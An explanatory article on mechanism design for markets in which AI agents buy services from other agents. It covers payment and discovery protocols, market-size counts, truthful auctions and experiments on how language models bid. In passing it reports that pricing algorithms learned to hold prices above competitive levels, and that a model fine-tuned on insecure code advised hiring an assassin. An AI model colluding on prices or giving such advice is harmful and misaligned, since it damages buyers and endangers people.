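# Mechanism design for markets where AI agents buy services from other AI agents

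## The market, its participants and what a mechanism must guarantee

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that makes decisions and payments for a person or firm, called its principal. Some agents now buy services from other agents. An agent with a research task may pay one provider for market data and another for code, often without a human approving either purchase. Such a market needs rules about who gets a job, what the buyer pays, who may take part and what happens when the work is bad. Economists call such a set of rules a mechanism, and mechanism design is the study of which rules lead self-interested participants to good outcomes.

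Mechanism design theory is decades older than AI agents, which change its setting in two ways. First, *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents make it cheaper to find out what people want, enforce contracts and verify identity, and that this widens the range of workable market designs. For example, an auction for a one-cent job isn't worth a person's time, but it may be practical if software places the bids. Second, the classical theorems are about rational players, and they may not hold for learned agents, whose behaviour comes from training or from past rounds of play.

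### One purchase, step by step

An agent that trades for a small firm might want a security check on a crypto token before buying it. In a permissionless market, which anyone may join without an operator's approval, three separate protocols can handle the purchase of this check.

The agent first has to find a provider. A2A (Agent2Agent) is a message protocol that Google released in April 2025 and that moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. As Ghumare explains in *A2A v1.0* (2026), a provider that uses A2A publishes an agent card, a small file at a fixed path on its web domain that lists its skills, its address and how to log in. A buyer that does not know the domain needs a registry. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a standard for such registries on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Its Identity Registry gives each agent a permanent identifier, which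 links to a registration file that can point to the agent card and a wallet.

The price comes next, usually as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. x402 is an open payment standard that revives an old and little-used web status code, 402 "Payment Required". Coinbase's *How it works* divides the exchange into nine steps:

1. The buyer's agent requests the service.
2. The server replies with a price, a payee and the payment options it accepts.
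3. The agent signs a payment and repeats the request with the signature attached.
4. The server asks a facilitator, a third-party service, to verify the payment.
5. The facilitator returns its answer.
6. The server does the work.
7. The server asks the facilitator to settle.
8. The facilitator reports the settlement.
9. The server hands over the result.

The facilitator only submits the buyer's signed payment to the blockchain; Cloudflare's developer documentation notes that it does not hold the money. The payment is usually in USDC, a stablecoin, meaning a token meant to keep the value of one dollar. Card networks are a poor fit for sums this small. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a standard online card fee of 2.9% plus 30 cents, and the fixed part alone is thirty times the price of a one-cent purchase.

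In this sequence, the payment settles before the buyer sees the work, so the buyer's agent cannot withhold the money if the security report is worthless.

A2A handles longer jobs as tasks. The providing agent moves a task through named states until it reaches one of four end states (completed, failed, canceled or rejected). The protocol calls the output an artifact. The buyer sees the card, the task's state and the artifact, but not the provider's model, tools or internal plan.

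In the last step, the client can rate the job by posting feedback to ERC-8004's Reputation Registry. The standard also specifies a Validation Registry for independent checks of the work, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, a 2026 study of ERC-8004 as deployed, found no live Validation Registry on the main networks it covered. On those networks, client feedback is therefore the only quality signal the standard provides.

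None of these layers determines who should get the job or at what price. A2A standardizes four objects (card, task, message and artifact), none of which is a bid. x402 transmits whatever price the seller has set, and ERC-8004 does not cover payment. The buyer, the seller or whoever runs the marketplace therefore has to choose the rule for allocating and pricing work. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) places the most critical risks before the work, when the market establishes which agents are credible, and after it, when somebody has to judge whether the result deserves payment.

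A single operator can also handle all the steps. The crypto exchange OKX opened a marketplace for agents in beta on 30 June 2026. According to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026), builders list agents and set prices in one half of it, while in the other half agents post work and pay when results arrive. Standardized services settle per call. For complex work, an escrow contract holds the buyer's money until delivery, which gives the buyer some of the leverage it lacks under plain x402. Each agent keeps a single identity that accumulates reputation across both kinds of work. Early sellers include the security firm CertiK, which checks wallets and tokens, and CoinAnk, which sells market data by the query, according to The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact*. The half where agents post work would suit a reverse auction,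 in which sellers bid to do a job and low bids win, but the announcement as The Block quotes it includes no rule for choosing among the agents that want a job.

### How large the market is

The published totals for x402 cover different periods and blockchains and follow different counting rules, so adding them together would be misleading. Among the careful counts, *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers the longest period, and *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on provider ratings, covers the most blockchains.

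| Count | Period | Blockchain | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | Base | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Ling and colleagues, looser rule | same | Solana | 49.5 million | $9.0 million |
| Ramji and colleagues | 23 March to 26 August 2026 | 16 blockchains | 66.1 million | $6.1 million |
| Jin and colleagues | 30 days, collected 3 August 2026 | Base | 11.6 million | $639,049 |

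The median payment in Ramji and colleagues' data is one cent. Jin and colleagues put the mean payment on Base at 5.5 cents and the daily total at about $21,000. In October 2026, Grigera Naón reported in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* that the analytics firm Chainalysis had counted more than 138 million agent payments on Base.

Registered identities have grown quickly too. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 under ERC-8004 in early August, along with 527,270 feedback records. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 agent identities by October. However, *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites research that found many registrations were placeholders rather than working agents.

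The number of payments is a poor measure of demand, because facilitators cover the network fees and an operator can pay itself millions of times for almost nothing. Ling and colleagues traced the flow of money on Base and found that 21.2% of payments were fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or that the money circled inside a closed group of wallets. Another 63.8% ran between wallets in one linked cluster. Because some of those could be the internal bookkeeping of a legitimate wallet company, they estimate the size of the independent economy as a range, from $187,861 to $20.3 million. The lower figure counts only payments to services in the public catalogue from payers with no traced link to them, and the upper figure counts everything they could not prove fictitious. Supply is just as thin. The 25,163 catalogue listings belonged to 811 distinct payees, and only 249 of those had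 ever earned ten dollars.

OKX's marketing chief, whom PYMNTS quotes in *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026), thinks agentic commerce could be a trillion-dollar market within five years. A trillion dollars is more than a hundred thousand times the yearly rate of the payments that Jin and colleagues measured, though agentic commerce is a wider category than x402. A market with so few independent buyers and sellers provides little field evidence about how agents compete, so for now the evidence has to come mostly from theory, simulations and laboratory markets.

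### What the rules should achieve

In the security check example, three sellers could do the check at costs of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 cents. The buyer's value for the check, the most it would pay, is 3 cents. The costs and the value are private, meaning that each is known only to the agent it belongs to. A seller's payoff is its payment minus its cost, so the lowest-cost seller gains 0.6 cents if it is paid one cent. The buyer's payoff is its value minus the price, so it gains 2 cents from the same sale.

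A seller has cost *c* and bids *b*, and the other sellers' bids are *r*. A mechanism for this job consists of two functions. The first, *x*(*b*, *r*), equals 1 if the seller gets the job and 0 otherwise. The second, *p*(*b*, *r*), is the payment to the seller. The seller's payoff is *p*(*b*, *r*) − *c* · *x*(*b*, *r*). Four properties of the mechanism matter most.

A mechanism is truthful if reporting the real cost is a best choice whatever the others do. (The technical name is dominant-strategy incentive compatible.) In symbols, for every *c*, *b* and *r*,

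*p*(*c*, *r*) − *c* · *x*(*c*, *r*) ≥ *p*(*b*, *r*) − *c* · *x*(*b*, *r*).

Paying the lowest bidder its own bid fails this test. The lowest-cost seller makes no profit if it bids its true cost of 0.4 cents, but makes 0.19 cents if it bids 0.59 when a rival bids 0.6.

A mechanism is individually rational if an honest participant never loses by taking part, which means the left side of the inequality is never negative. An entry fee of 0.1 cent for every bidder breaks this condition, because losing bidders end up 0.1 cent worse off.

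Budget balance means the market pays out no more than it takes in. If the seller receives 1.2 cents and the buyer pays 1 cent, the operator must cover the 0.2-cent difference on every job.

An allocation of work is efficient when it maximizes total value minus total cost. Giving the job to the seller whose cost is 0.9 cents when the seller whose cost is 0.4 cents is available wastes half a cent. Efficiency does not depend on who receives the gain.

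A posted x402 price already has the first two properties for a buyer who knows what the service is worth. The buyer can buy if its value exceeds the price and decline otherwise, and it gains nothing by misrepresenting that value. But a posted price can easily fail to have the fourth property. If the seller's cost is 0.4 cents, the posted price is 1 cent and the buyer's value is 0.7 cents, the two do not trade and a potential gain of 0.3 cents is lost. Negotiation or an auction might recover that gain, but would give at least one participant a reason to misreport its value or cost.

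### The revelation principle

Real mechanisms can be far more elaborate than a single round of bids, with counter-offers, secret reserve prices and several stages. The revelation principle lets theorists ignore most of this variety. Allan Gibbard proved it for dominant strategies in 1973, and several economists soon extended it to other equilibria. If a mechanism has an equilibrium, meaning that each participant's strategy is a best reply to the others', then there is a second mechanism with the same outcome in which participants simply report their private costs and values. Honest reporting is an equilibrium of this second mechanism. If each original strategy was best whatever the others did, the second mechanism is also truthful in the strong sense above.

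To prove this, suppose a seller with cost *c* plays strategy *s*(*c*) in the original market. Add a middleman who asks the seller for its cost, hears *b*, and plays *s*(*b*) on the seller's behalf. A seller who lies to the middleman gets exactly what it would have got by playing *s*(*b*) itself. That cannot beat *s*(*c*), which was already a best reply, so the seller gains nothing by lying. So if no truthful mechanism can reach some goal, no mechanism with dominant strategies can either.

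An AI agent that bids for its principal is much like this middleman. But the middleman in the proof plays the equilibrium strategy exactly, while a learned agent plays whatever strategy its training or experience has produced. Two market rules that are equivalent under the revelation principle can therefore lead to different prices when learned agents use them.

### Three kinds of learned agent

Reinforcement learners try actions, record the payoffs and shift toward those that earned more. No-regret learners do this with a guarantee about regret, which is the total payoff of the best single action in hindsight minus the total payoff the algorithm earned. Their regret after *T* rounds, divided by *T*, tends to zero or below as *T* grows. Theorists like this property because they can prove it for a given algorithm and then reason about a market full of such algorithms without assuming that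 anyone has solved the game.

A prompted language model receives its goal and the market rules as text. Its weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed while it plays, so it can learn from earlier rounds only through the text it can read when it decides. Its habits come from next-word prediction, later fine-tuning and, as Hadfield and Koh point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), filters and system prompts that users generally cannot see. None of this guarantees a bound on the model's regret.

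The third kind is a language model that its developer fine-tunes on market play, using records of good bids or the profits themselves to update its weights. Profit then shapes its behavior as it does a reinforcement learner's, but the model starts with what it learned in earlier training. The side effects of this fine-tuning are hard to foresee. Hadfield and Koh describe an experiment in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also suggested that a user with marriage trouble hire an assassin. The experiment did not involve markets, but it is a reason to check what else changes in a model trained to bid well.

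### Five assumptions behind the guarantees

Theorems about markets lean on some or all of five assumptions about the participants, and agent markets put each of them in doubt.

1. Stable preferences. An agent ranks outcomes the same way from round to round and however someone words the question. Without that, there is no fixed cost or value for it to report. The evidence on language models is split: Hadfield and Koh cite Mazeika and colleagues, who found choices consistent with maximizing expected utility, and also Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, who dispute that the models have stable preferences. An agent with perfectly stable preferences may still have the wrong ones, since no training objective spells out everything its principal wants.

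2. Best-responding participants. Each agent picks the action that pays it most, given what the others do. Truthfulness makes honesty the best bid, but it does not make an agent find that bid. A model that has read a great deal about shrewd negotiation might shade its offer in a market where shading can only hurt it.

3. Independent action. Agents do not coordinate their bids, whether by agreement or through learning. The inequality for truthfulness covers one participant changing its report alone, and a group that changes its reports together is outside it. Hadfield and Koh review laboratory and field studies in which separate pricing algorithms arrived at prices above the competitive level. They also raise the possibility of a vendor selling competing firms agents that are good at keeping prices up.

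4. One identity each. Every participant bids, pays and rates under a single name. On Base this is plainly false. Ling and colleagues found one operator that had funded 337 wallets in identical amounts of 40 or 50 dollars, and those wallets made 31.6 million payments to the operator's own address. Counting by wallet, the 112 most active payers account for just over half of all payments on Base. Counting by the operators behind the wallets, three do.

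5. Observable outcomes. The market can tell whether the work was done and how well, so that payment can depend on it. An x402 record proves that money moved, and an A2A task reads "completed" because the provider marked it so. Neither would reveal that the security report was nonsense. The text of Ethereum's standard concedes that it cannot guarantee that the capabilities an agent advertises work or are harmless.

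## Pricing rules that make honest bids the best bids

The simplest way to give competing sellers a reason to bid honestly is a sealed-bid reverse auction in which the lowest bidder wins and is paid the amount of the second-lowest bid. William Vickrey published the idea behind this second-price rule in 1961.

### Why no misreport helps

In the security check example, sellers A, B and C have costs of 4, 6 and 9 tenths of a cent. If all three bid their costs, A wins, receives 6 tenths and makes a profit of 2 tenths. A seller that changes its bid can only change whether it wins, so the table covers every misreport.

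| Seller | Cost | Lowest rival bid | Profit if honest | Profit from any winning bid | Profit from any losing bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| C | 9 | 4 | 0 | −5 | 0 |

A can bid 1 or 5.9 and still receive 6. If it bids more than 6, it loses a profitable job. B could win by bidding below 4, but it would then receive 4 for work that costs it 6. C would lose even more money. A tie-break only determines which of the last two columns applies.

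The same reasoning works for any numbers. If the lowest rival bid is *r*, a seller with cost *c* earns *r* − *c* by winning and nothing by losing. An honest bid wins when *r* is above *c* and loses when *r* is below it, so the seller wins exactly when the job is profitable. This holds whatever the rivals bid, so a seller's agent doesn't need to predict their bids. It does need to know its own cost, which for a language model depends on how much text the job will take. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models actually bid honestly.

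B's bid affects A's income. If B bids 8 instead of 6, A receives 8. B gains nothing from this unless A shares the money, which is how a bidding ring can profit.

### The general rule: VCG payments

Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended Vickrey's idea in the early 1970s to any number of jobs and participants, and the general rule, VCG, carries all three names. Let *a* be an allocation, meaning a full assignment of jobs to sellers. Seller *i* has true cost *c*ᵢ(*a*), which is zero if it gets no work, and reports *b*ᵢ(*a*). The market chooses the allocation *a*\* with the lowest total reported cost. It then pays seller *i*

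*p*ᵢ = *M*₋ᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ *b*ⱼ(*a*\*),

where *M*₋ᵢ is the lowest reported cost of getting all the work done without *i*. So each seller receives the amount that its presence saves the others. In the example, the work would cost 6 without A, and with A the others spend nothing, so A receives 6.

The proof of truthfulness takes a few lines. Seller *i*'s payoff is its payment minus its true cost:

*M*₋ᵢ − [*c*ᵢ(*a*\*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ *b*ⱼ(*a*\*)].

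Seller *i* cannot influence *M*₋ᵢ, so it does best when the bracket is as small as possible. The bracket is the total cost, with *i*'s own part counted at its true value. If *i* reports honestly, the market minimizes this quantity, so no lie can make it smaller. VCG is also individually rational, because the market could have left *i* idle at a total cost of *M*₋ᵢ and chose an allocation that costs no more.

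But VCG can be expensive for the buyer. Suppose a workflow has three steps, each with one specialist whose cost is 1, and a generalist could do the whole workflow at a cost of 10. VCG picks the specialists. If any one of them were missing, the buyer would need the generalist, so each specialist receives 10 − 2 = 8, and the buyer pays 24 for work that costs the specialists 3.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Priced Micro-Markets*, propose capping the total VCG payments for a workflow at the buyer's declared budget. They state that the rule is truthful but give no proof, and they don't specify how to shrink the payments. Shrinking them in proportion would break truthfulness. With a budget of 12, each specialist in the example receives 4 when all bid honestly. If one of them claims a cost of 3 instead of 1, the uncapped payments become 8 for the liar and 6 for each of the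 others. Scaling this total of 20 down to 12 gives the liar 4.8 instead of 4.

### Assigning tasks to self-interested machines

Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen brought VCG into computer science in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (1999). They asked how to assign tasks to machines when only a machine's owner knows how long it would take to do each task, and owners care only about profit. Their MinWork mechanism runs a separate second-price auction for each task. The machine with the shortest reported time gets the task, and its owner receives a payment equal to the second-shortest reported time. This is VCG with machine time as the cost, so it is truthful and minimizes total machine time.

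Nisan and Ronen, however, wanted to finish the last task as early as possible. Suppose there are ten tasks and ten machines, and one machine takes 60 minutes per task while the others take 61. MinWork gives all ten tasks to the fastest machine, which needs ten hours. Giving each machine one task would take 61 minutes. With *n* machines, MinWork can take up to *n* times as long as the best schedule. Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a better ratio, and Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács proved it in 2023. A buyer that cares more about speed than total cost must therefore accept the risk of a much slower schedule to get truthful bids.

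### When the allocation is only approximate

The proof of truthfulness depends on the market finding the best allocation, but that search can take too long when there are many jobs and shared resources. Nisan and Ronen showed in later work that combining a quick approximation with VCG payments is usually not truthful.

Suppose two servers can each run one job. Buyer P needs server 1 and values its job at 8. Buyer R needs server 2 and values its job at 7. Buyer Q needs both servers and values its job at 10. Serving P and R is best, for a total of 15, but a greedy rule that admits the highest bid first picks Q, which leaves no server for P or R. When buyers bid, VCG charges each one the value that the others lose because it takes part.

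If P is honest, it gets nothing. If P bids 11, the greedy rule admits P and then R. The rule would have served Q for a value of 10 if P were absent, but the others get only 7 with P present. P therefore pays the difference, 3, and gains 5 by lying.

In this case the lie leads to the better allocation, but P risked overpaying. If R's value had been 1, P would have paid 9 for a job worth 8. P now has to guess the other bids, which it would not need to do in a truthful auction.

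The market can fix the incentives by charging each winner the lowest bid that would still have won. This works when each buyer has one job and one private value, and raising a bid never turns a win into a loss. Under the greedy rule, Q then pays 8, and neither P nor R can profit from lying. But the total value is still 10 instead of 15.

Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum*, identify which services avoid this problem. In their model, each upstream resource, such as a camera feed or a hosted model, has limited capacity and supports a set of end services. If every pair of these sets is either nested or disjoint, the feasible allocations form a polymatroid, a system of capacity limits with diminishing returns. If each task also needs one unit of service, a greedy rule finds the exact optimum. The two servers above violate the condition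 on sets, because both support Q's job and each also supports a job that the other does not.

For services that meet the condition, and under further assumptions about buyers' values, Lovén and colleagues prove that a market can compute the best allocation efficiently. If the market also uses VCG payments, honest reporting is a dominant strategy for each buyer acting alone. Their new contribution is to connect a dependency graph to the standard theorems behind these results.

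Their simulations compare a tree of eight resources with a version that has one extra link, so that two sets cross. At high load, the greedy rule fell short of the optimum in 14.7% of rounds on the crossed version. Even the worst round reached 95.3% of the optimum, but these small shortfalls were enough to make some lies profitable. Across 20 combinations of demand and capacity, the researchers found profitable lies in all 13 where the greedy rule was inexact and in none of the others, and they also found none on the tree.

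The paper's other market rule needs less computation but gives agents a weaker incentive to bid honestly. It adjusts prices for 15 steps and then rations capacity by reported surplus. Even on the tree, agents could gain by lying in 12 of the 20 settings. Buyers usually gained by overstating their values by 10% to 30%, which moved them up the queue.

Lovén and colleagues suggest that an intermediary, or "integrator", should package the tangled resources and sell them as one service with a single conservative capacity. In simulations of the crossed version, this made the greedy rule exact again, but the market admitted roughly a fifth less work. The simulations cover only the demand side, with no seller costs to misreport, and assume that integrators are honest.

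### Two-sided markets and their deficit

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when one buyer and one seller both have private information, no mechanism can be efficient, individually rational and budget-balanced while also making honest reporting an equilibrium. Their result assumes that the buyer's value and the seller's cost are independent random draws from overlapping ranges. It holds even if honesty only has to be the best choice on average, against an honest counterpart. By the revelation principle, it also applies to every haggling protocol that two agents might use.

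VCG shows where the money runs out. If the value *v* exceeds the cost *c*, the two trade, the buyer pays *c* and the seller receives *v*. Each side gains *v* − *c*, but the trade creates that amount only once, so an outsider has to supply the other half. If *v* and *c* are uniform between 0 and 1, the expected subsidy per pair is

∫₀¹ ∫₀ᵛ (*v* − *c*) d*c* d*v* = ∫₀¹ *v*²/2 d*v* = 1/6.

Half of all pairs do not trade, so the subsidy averages 1/3 per completed trade.

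A different payment rule can't reduce this deficit. Any other mechanism that makes the same trades and keeps honesty an equilibrium gives each side the same expected payoff as VCG plus a constant. The constant can't be negative, because a buyer with value 0 and a seller with cost 1 earn nothing under VCG and would otherwise lose by taking part.

The alternative is to give up some trades. The expected gain from all worthwhile trades is also 1/6. If an operator fixes the price at 1/2, the pair trades when *v* is above 1/2 and *c* is below it. This happens a quarter of the time, with an average gain of 1/2, so the expected gain is 1/8, or 75% of the maximum. A seller that sets its own price, as under x402, would post (1 + *c*)/2 to maximize its expected profit, and the expected total gain is again 1/8. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that the best mechanism without a subsidy reaches 9/64, about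 84% of the maximum, so for a single buyer and seller it improves only modestly on a posted price.

Larger markets can do better. Preston McAfee's double auction, from 1992, gives up at most one worthwhile trade, whatever the size of the market. Suppose three buyers value a service at 10, 8 and 5, and three sellers have costs of 2, 4 and 7. McAfee's rule works as follows:

1. Rank buyers from high to low and sellers from low to high, and pair them off. The pairs are (10, 2), (8, 4) and (5, 7), and the first two are worth making.
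2. Take the midpoint of the first pair that should not trade. Here it is (5 + 7)/2 = 6.
3. If the last worthwhile pair accepts that price, all worthwhile pairs trade at it. The buyer at 8 and the seller at 4 both accept 6, so two trades happen at 6 and the market balances exactly.
4. If that pair does not accept the price, drop the pair and use its bids as prices for the rest.

The last step applies if the third seller's cost rises from 7 to 12. The midpoint is then 8.5, which is more than the buyer at 8 will pay. That buyer and the seller at 4 drop out, the buyer at 10 pays 8, the seller at 2 receives 4, and the operator keeps the difference of 4. The market loses a trade worth 4 out of possible total gains of 12.

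Lying doesn't help because participants who trade never set their own price. In the original market, the buyer at 5 could trade only by bidding above 8, and would then pay 8. The seller at 7 could trade only by bidding below 4, and would then receive 4. VCG would make the same two trades, but each buyer would pay 5 and each seller would receive 7, leaving a deficit of 4.

McAfee's rule assumes that each trader buys or sells one unit of the same good, so it may suit standard data queries but does not suit services whose value depends on which agent does the work.

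### How agent markets deal with the deficit

*IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents an auction for such services. A trusted hub collects requests from clients and matches them with language-model agents. For every possible match, the hub predicts quality, delay and cost, partly from how much of the conversation the agent already has in its cache. It combines these predictions into a net value for each match and selects the set of matches with the highest total.

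Each client pays the cost of its own job plus the net value that other clients lose because it takes part. If two clients value an agent's only free slot at 10 and 7 and the job costs 4, the first client gets the slot and pays 7. The agent receives 4 and the hub keeps 3.

Liu and colleagues prove that the matching is exact, that honest reporting is a dominant strategy for clients, and that the hub never runs a deficit. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem does not apply because only clients have private information. The hub calculates sellers' costs from token counts and prices, and the proof assumes these costs are accurate. The pricing rule does not give sellers a comparable incentive to be honest, because each seller is paid its stated cost. A seller that can influence that figure, for example by setting its own token price, gains by raising it as long as it keeps the job.

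The proof also takes the hub's predictions as given. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) studies a VCG mechanism that estimates each participant's costs from *K* choices between pairs of allocations. Because the estimates contain error, the mechanism guarantees only that, with high probability, no participant gains more than a small amount ε by lying and an honest one loses at most ε. This bound shrinks roughly as 1/√*K*, so halving it takes about four times as many choices. The result assumes that costs are a linear function of known features, and it doesn't carry over to IEMAS's predictor. It also suggests a problem for one-cent jobs, where even a small ε can exceed the profit.

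Liu and colleagues tested IEMAS's performance on a small set of graphics cards. On a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, agents reused cached text 80% of the time, compared with 53% for the best competing method. The reported cost saving on that benchmark is about 35% relative to a method that cost 10.5, but only 27% relative to another method in the results that cost 9.5. They also ran four scripted bidding styles for 100 rounds. The honest one earned the most, which is consistent with the theorem but doesn't establish that honesty beats every alternative.

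The deficit problem arises at every step of a multi-step workflow. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) let agents buy a half-finished task, work on it and auction it to the next agent. The last agent collects the reward for the finished task. An agent that expects to spend 2 cents on computation and then resell the task for 50 cents values it at 48 cents.

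Michael Chang and colleagues proved in 2020 that, with second-price auctions in this chain, an agent that considers only the current transaction can do no better than to bid its true value. They also proved that the best overall plan is an equilibrium. To pass the full value back up the chain without a subsidy, they assumed that every agent has an exact clone, which makes the two highest bids equal. The winner therefore pays all that the task is worth to it and makes no profit. Gemp and colleagues point out that an agent has no reason to join such a market, and its owner has no reason to clone it.

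Gemp and colleagues' own results are all experimental. In a simulated chain of translators with one agent per language pair, some agents were the only possible buyer. Under the second-price rule, one such buyer paid nothing while the seller was due the full bid, so the platform had to cover the 88-cent difference. When sellers received only what buyers paid, they could not cover their costs and the market collapsed. A first-price rule, under which the winner pays its own bid, also failed because a lone buyer learned to bid almost nothing. With two competitors per language pair, the first-price market worked for two of the four bidding algorithms, and with four competitors it worked for all of them.

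The researchers therefore chose first-price auctions for their language-model experiments. These auctions need no subsidy, but they don't make honest bids the best bids, so how well the market works depends on how agents learn to lower their bids. In a simulated news market, agents completed 73.4% of tasks using an algorithm that lowers bids after a win and raises them after a loss. Under the same auction rule, they completed 40.0% using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A single controller running the same model completed 48.4%. In the second-price runs, the researchers fixed each bid at the agent's estimated value, so those runs are not evidence that agents would choose to bid honestly.

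### Auctions that only rank

Some proposals call a scoring formula an "auction". *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) divides a question into subtasks and gives each one to the model with the highest score, which is a function of its confidence minus a weighted cost. No payment depends on the bids, so truthfulness in the economic sense does not apply.

Agora instead relies on calibration, adjusting a model's stated confidence to match its past accuracy. The system did worse than a single model on four of five benchmarks without calibration, and better on all five with it. Calibration corrects for honest overconfidence, but a seller that profits from winning could change how it reports confidence once the adjustment is in place.

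*Agent Exchange* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a payment equal to the second-highest score plus a small increment, but proves nothing about incentives. Its simulation assumes honest reports and only ranks agents by a weighted score. Average quality was 0.934 with the auction and 0.929 with random assignment.

A scoring rule can make it best for sellers to bid their true costs if it is paired with the right payment rule and the market knows the quality of the work. One such rule scores each bid by the value of the work minus its price. Seller D offers work worth 20 at its cost of 4, for a score of 16, and seller E offers work worth 25 at its cost of 11, for a score of 14. D wins and is paid 6, the price at which its score would equal E's. D cannot increase that payment by bidding a different price. But if the market relies on D's own report of quality, D can raise the payment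 to 16 by claiming that its work is worth 30.

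## Whether language-model agents bid truthfully

Bidding one's true value is the best strategy under Vickrey's rule and VCG, but a given language model may not bid this way. To test whether it does, researchers have to set the bidder's true value themselves and compare the bid with it.

### Sealed bids and an ascending clock

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) ran this test with three agents competing for one item. Each agent learned its own value for the item, a random whole-dollar amount from $0 to $49. In one version, the agents submitted sealed bids, and the highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. In the other, a clock raised the price by 50 cents at a time, and each agent chose at every step whether to stay or leave for good. The last agent remaining won and paid the price at which the second-last had left. Honest agents would get essentially the same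 result in both versions.

The researchers tested four models from 2024 and early 2025, chosen because they could follow the task but still made enough errors to study. The table shows the average bid minus the true value, in dollars.

| Model | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

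All four models bid below their values on average in the sealed-bid auction, and all four came closer to their values in the clock auction. Claude's small average shortfall understates its errors because its high and low bids partly cancelled out. Its sealed bids missed its values by about $2, some above and some below. In the clock auction, losing agents dropped out within $0.33 to $1.16 of their values, depending on the model, and none stayed in materially past its value.

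Before each bid, the agent wrote a short plan. The most common plan for sealed bids was to go slightly below value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense when winners pay their own bids, but in a second-price auction it only risks losing a profitable purchase. With three bidders, the equilibrium bid is two-thirds of value if the winner pays the highest bid, exactly the value if the winner pays the second-highest, and twice the value if the winner pays the third-highest. GPT-4o followed much the same plan under all three rules, bidding 82%, 88% and 88% of its value, respectively. In a reverse auction, the same habit would presumably lead sellers to quote more than their costs.

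In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared models with human results that they reconstructed from published experiments. In second-price auctions, the average human error was 5.7% of the average truthful bid, mostly from bidding too high, whereas GPT-4o's error was 8.7%, mostly from bidding too low. The error was 55% for Llama-3-8B, a small model, and 0.2% for GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers.

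### Why the clock is easier

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, explains how one auction can be harder for bidders than another with the same incentives. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at any point where a bidder could first depart from it, the best possible result of departing is no better than the worst possible result of following it. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every participant has such a strategy.

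In a clock auction for sellers, the price falls until one seller remains. Seller A from the security check example has a cost of 4 tenths of a cent. If A leaves when the price is 7 tenths, it earns nothing. If it stays and plans to leave at 4, the worst it can earn is also nothing, so staying is safe. Once the price is below 4, A can at best earn nothing by staying and may lose money, so it should leave. A can make each of these decisions without thinking about its rivals.

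Now suppose A must submit a sealed quote and is choosing between an honest 4 and a dishonest 5. A quote of 5 might win when the lowest rival asks 9, for a profit of 5. A quote of 4 might lose, for a profit of 0. Because the best result of the dishonest quote beats the worst result of the honest one, comparing those two results doesn't show that honesty is safe. A has to compare the quotes separately for each price a rival might ask, as in the proof for Vickrey's rule. Economists call this contingent reasoning.

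Li tested three pairs of mechanisms in the laboratory, and in each pair people chose the dominant strategy significantly more often under the obviously strategy-proof version. The difference persisted after five rounds with feedback.

*Bayesian and Randomized Clock Auctions* (2022) notes that staying in a clock auction until the price passes one's value is obviously dominant however the auctioneer chooses the prices, so a marketplace has some freedom in how it runs the clock. Allocating several items is harder. *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2023) treats the single-item case as solved and studies how much of the possible welfare obviously strategy-proof mechanisms can achieve with several. Li proves that no such mechanism can reproduce top trading cycles, a standard method for exchanging goods, among three or more participants.

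A clock auction is also expensive to run with language models. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, an agent could have to answer almost 100 questions instead of one. For a one-cent job, the answers might cost more than the work. The agent could give its limit to a simple program that answers for it, but choosing that limit is equivalent to making a sealed bid. In tests by Shah and colleagues, GPT-5-mini never completed the steps of the clock auction. It responded with the dominant strategy outright, and the researchers recorded no clock bids for it.

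A simpler option is to keep the sealed bid but describe it as the price at which the agent would leave a clock auction. Shah and colleagues found that this description helped GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku but not Gemini 2.0 Flash. In Zhu and colleagues' prompts, it helped Gemma greatly but made Gemini's bidding much worse.

### Instructions that help and instructions that hurt

Zhu and colleagues also kept the sealed auction and changed only the text around it. The most useful addition was a "payoff tree" that described two paths. If the agent bids highest, it wins and pays the second-highest bid; otherwise, it pays nothing. The text also explained that the bid determines the path but not the payment. A shorter safety statement contained only this last point.

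| Added text | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff tree | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| Safety statement | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| Consider what the others will bid | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| Consider what the others expect you to bid | $3.16 | $3.87 |
| Take on a risk-averse personality | $3.20 | $4.71 |

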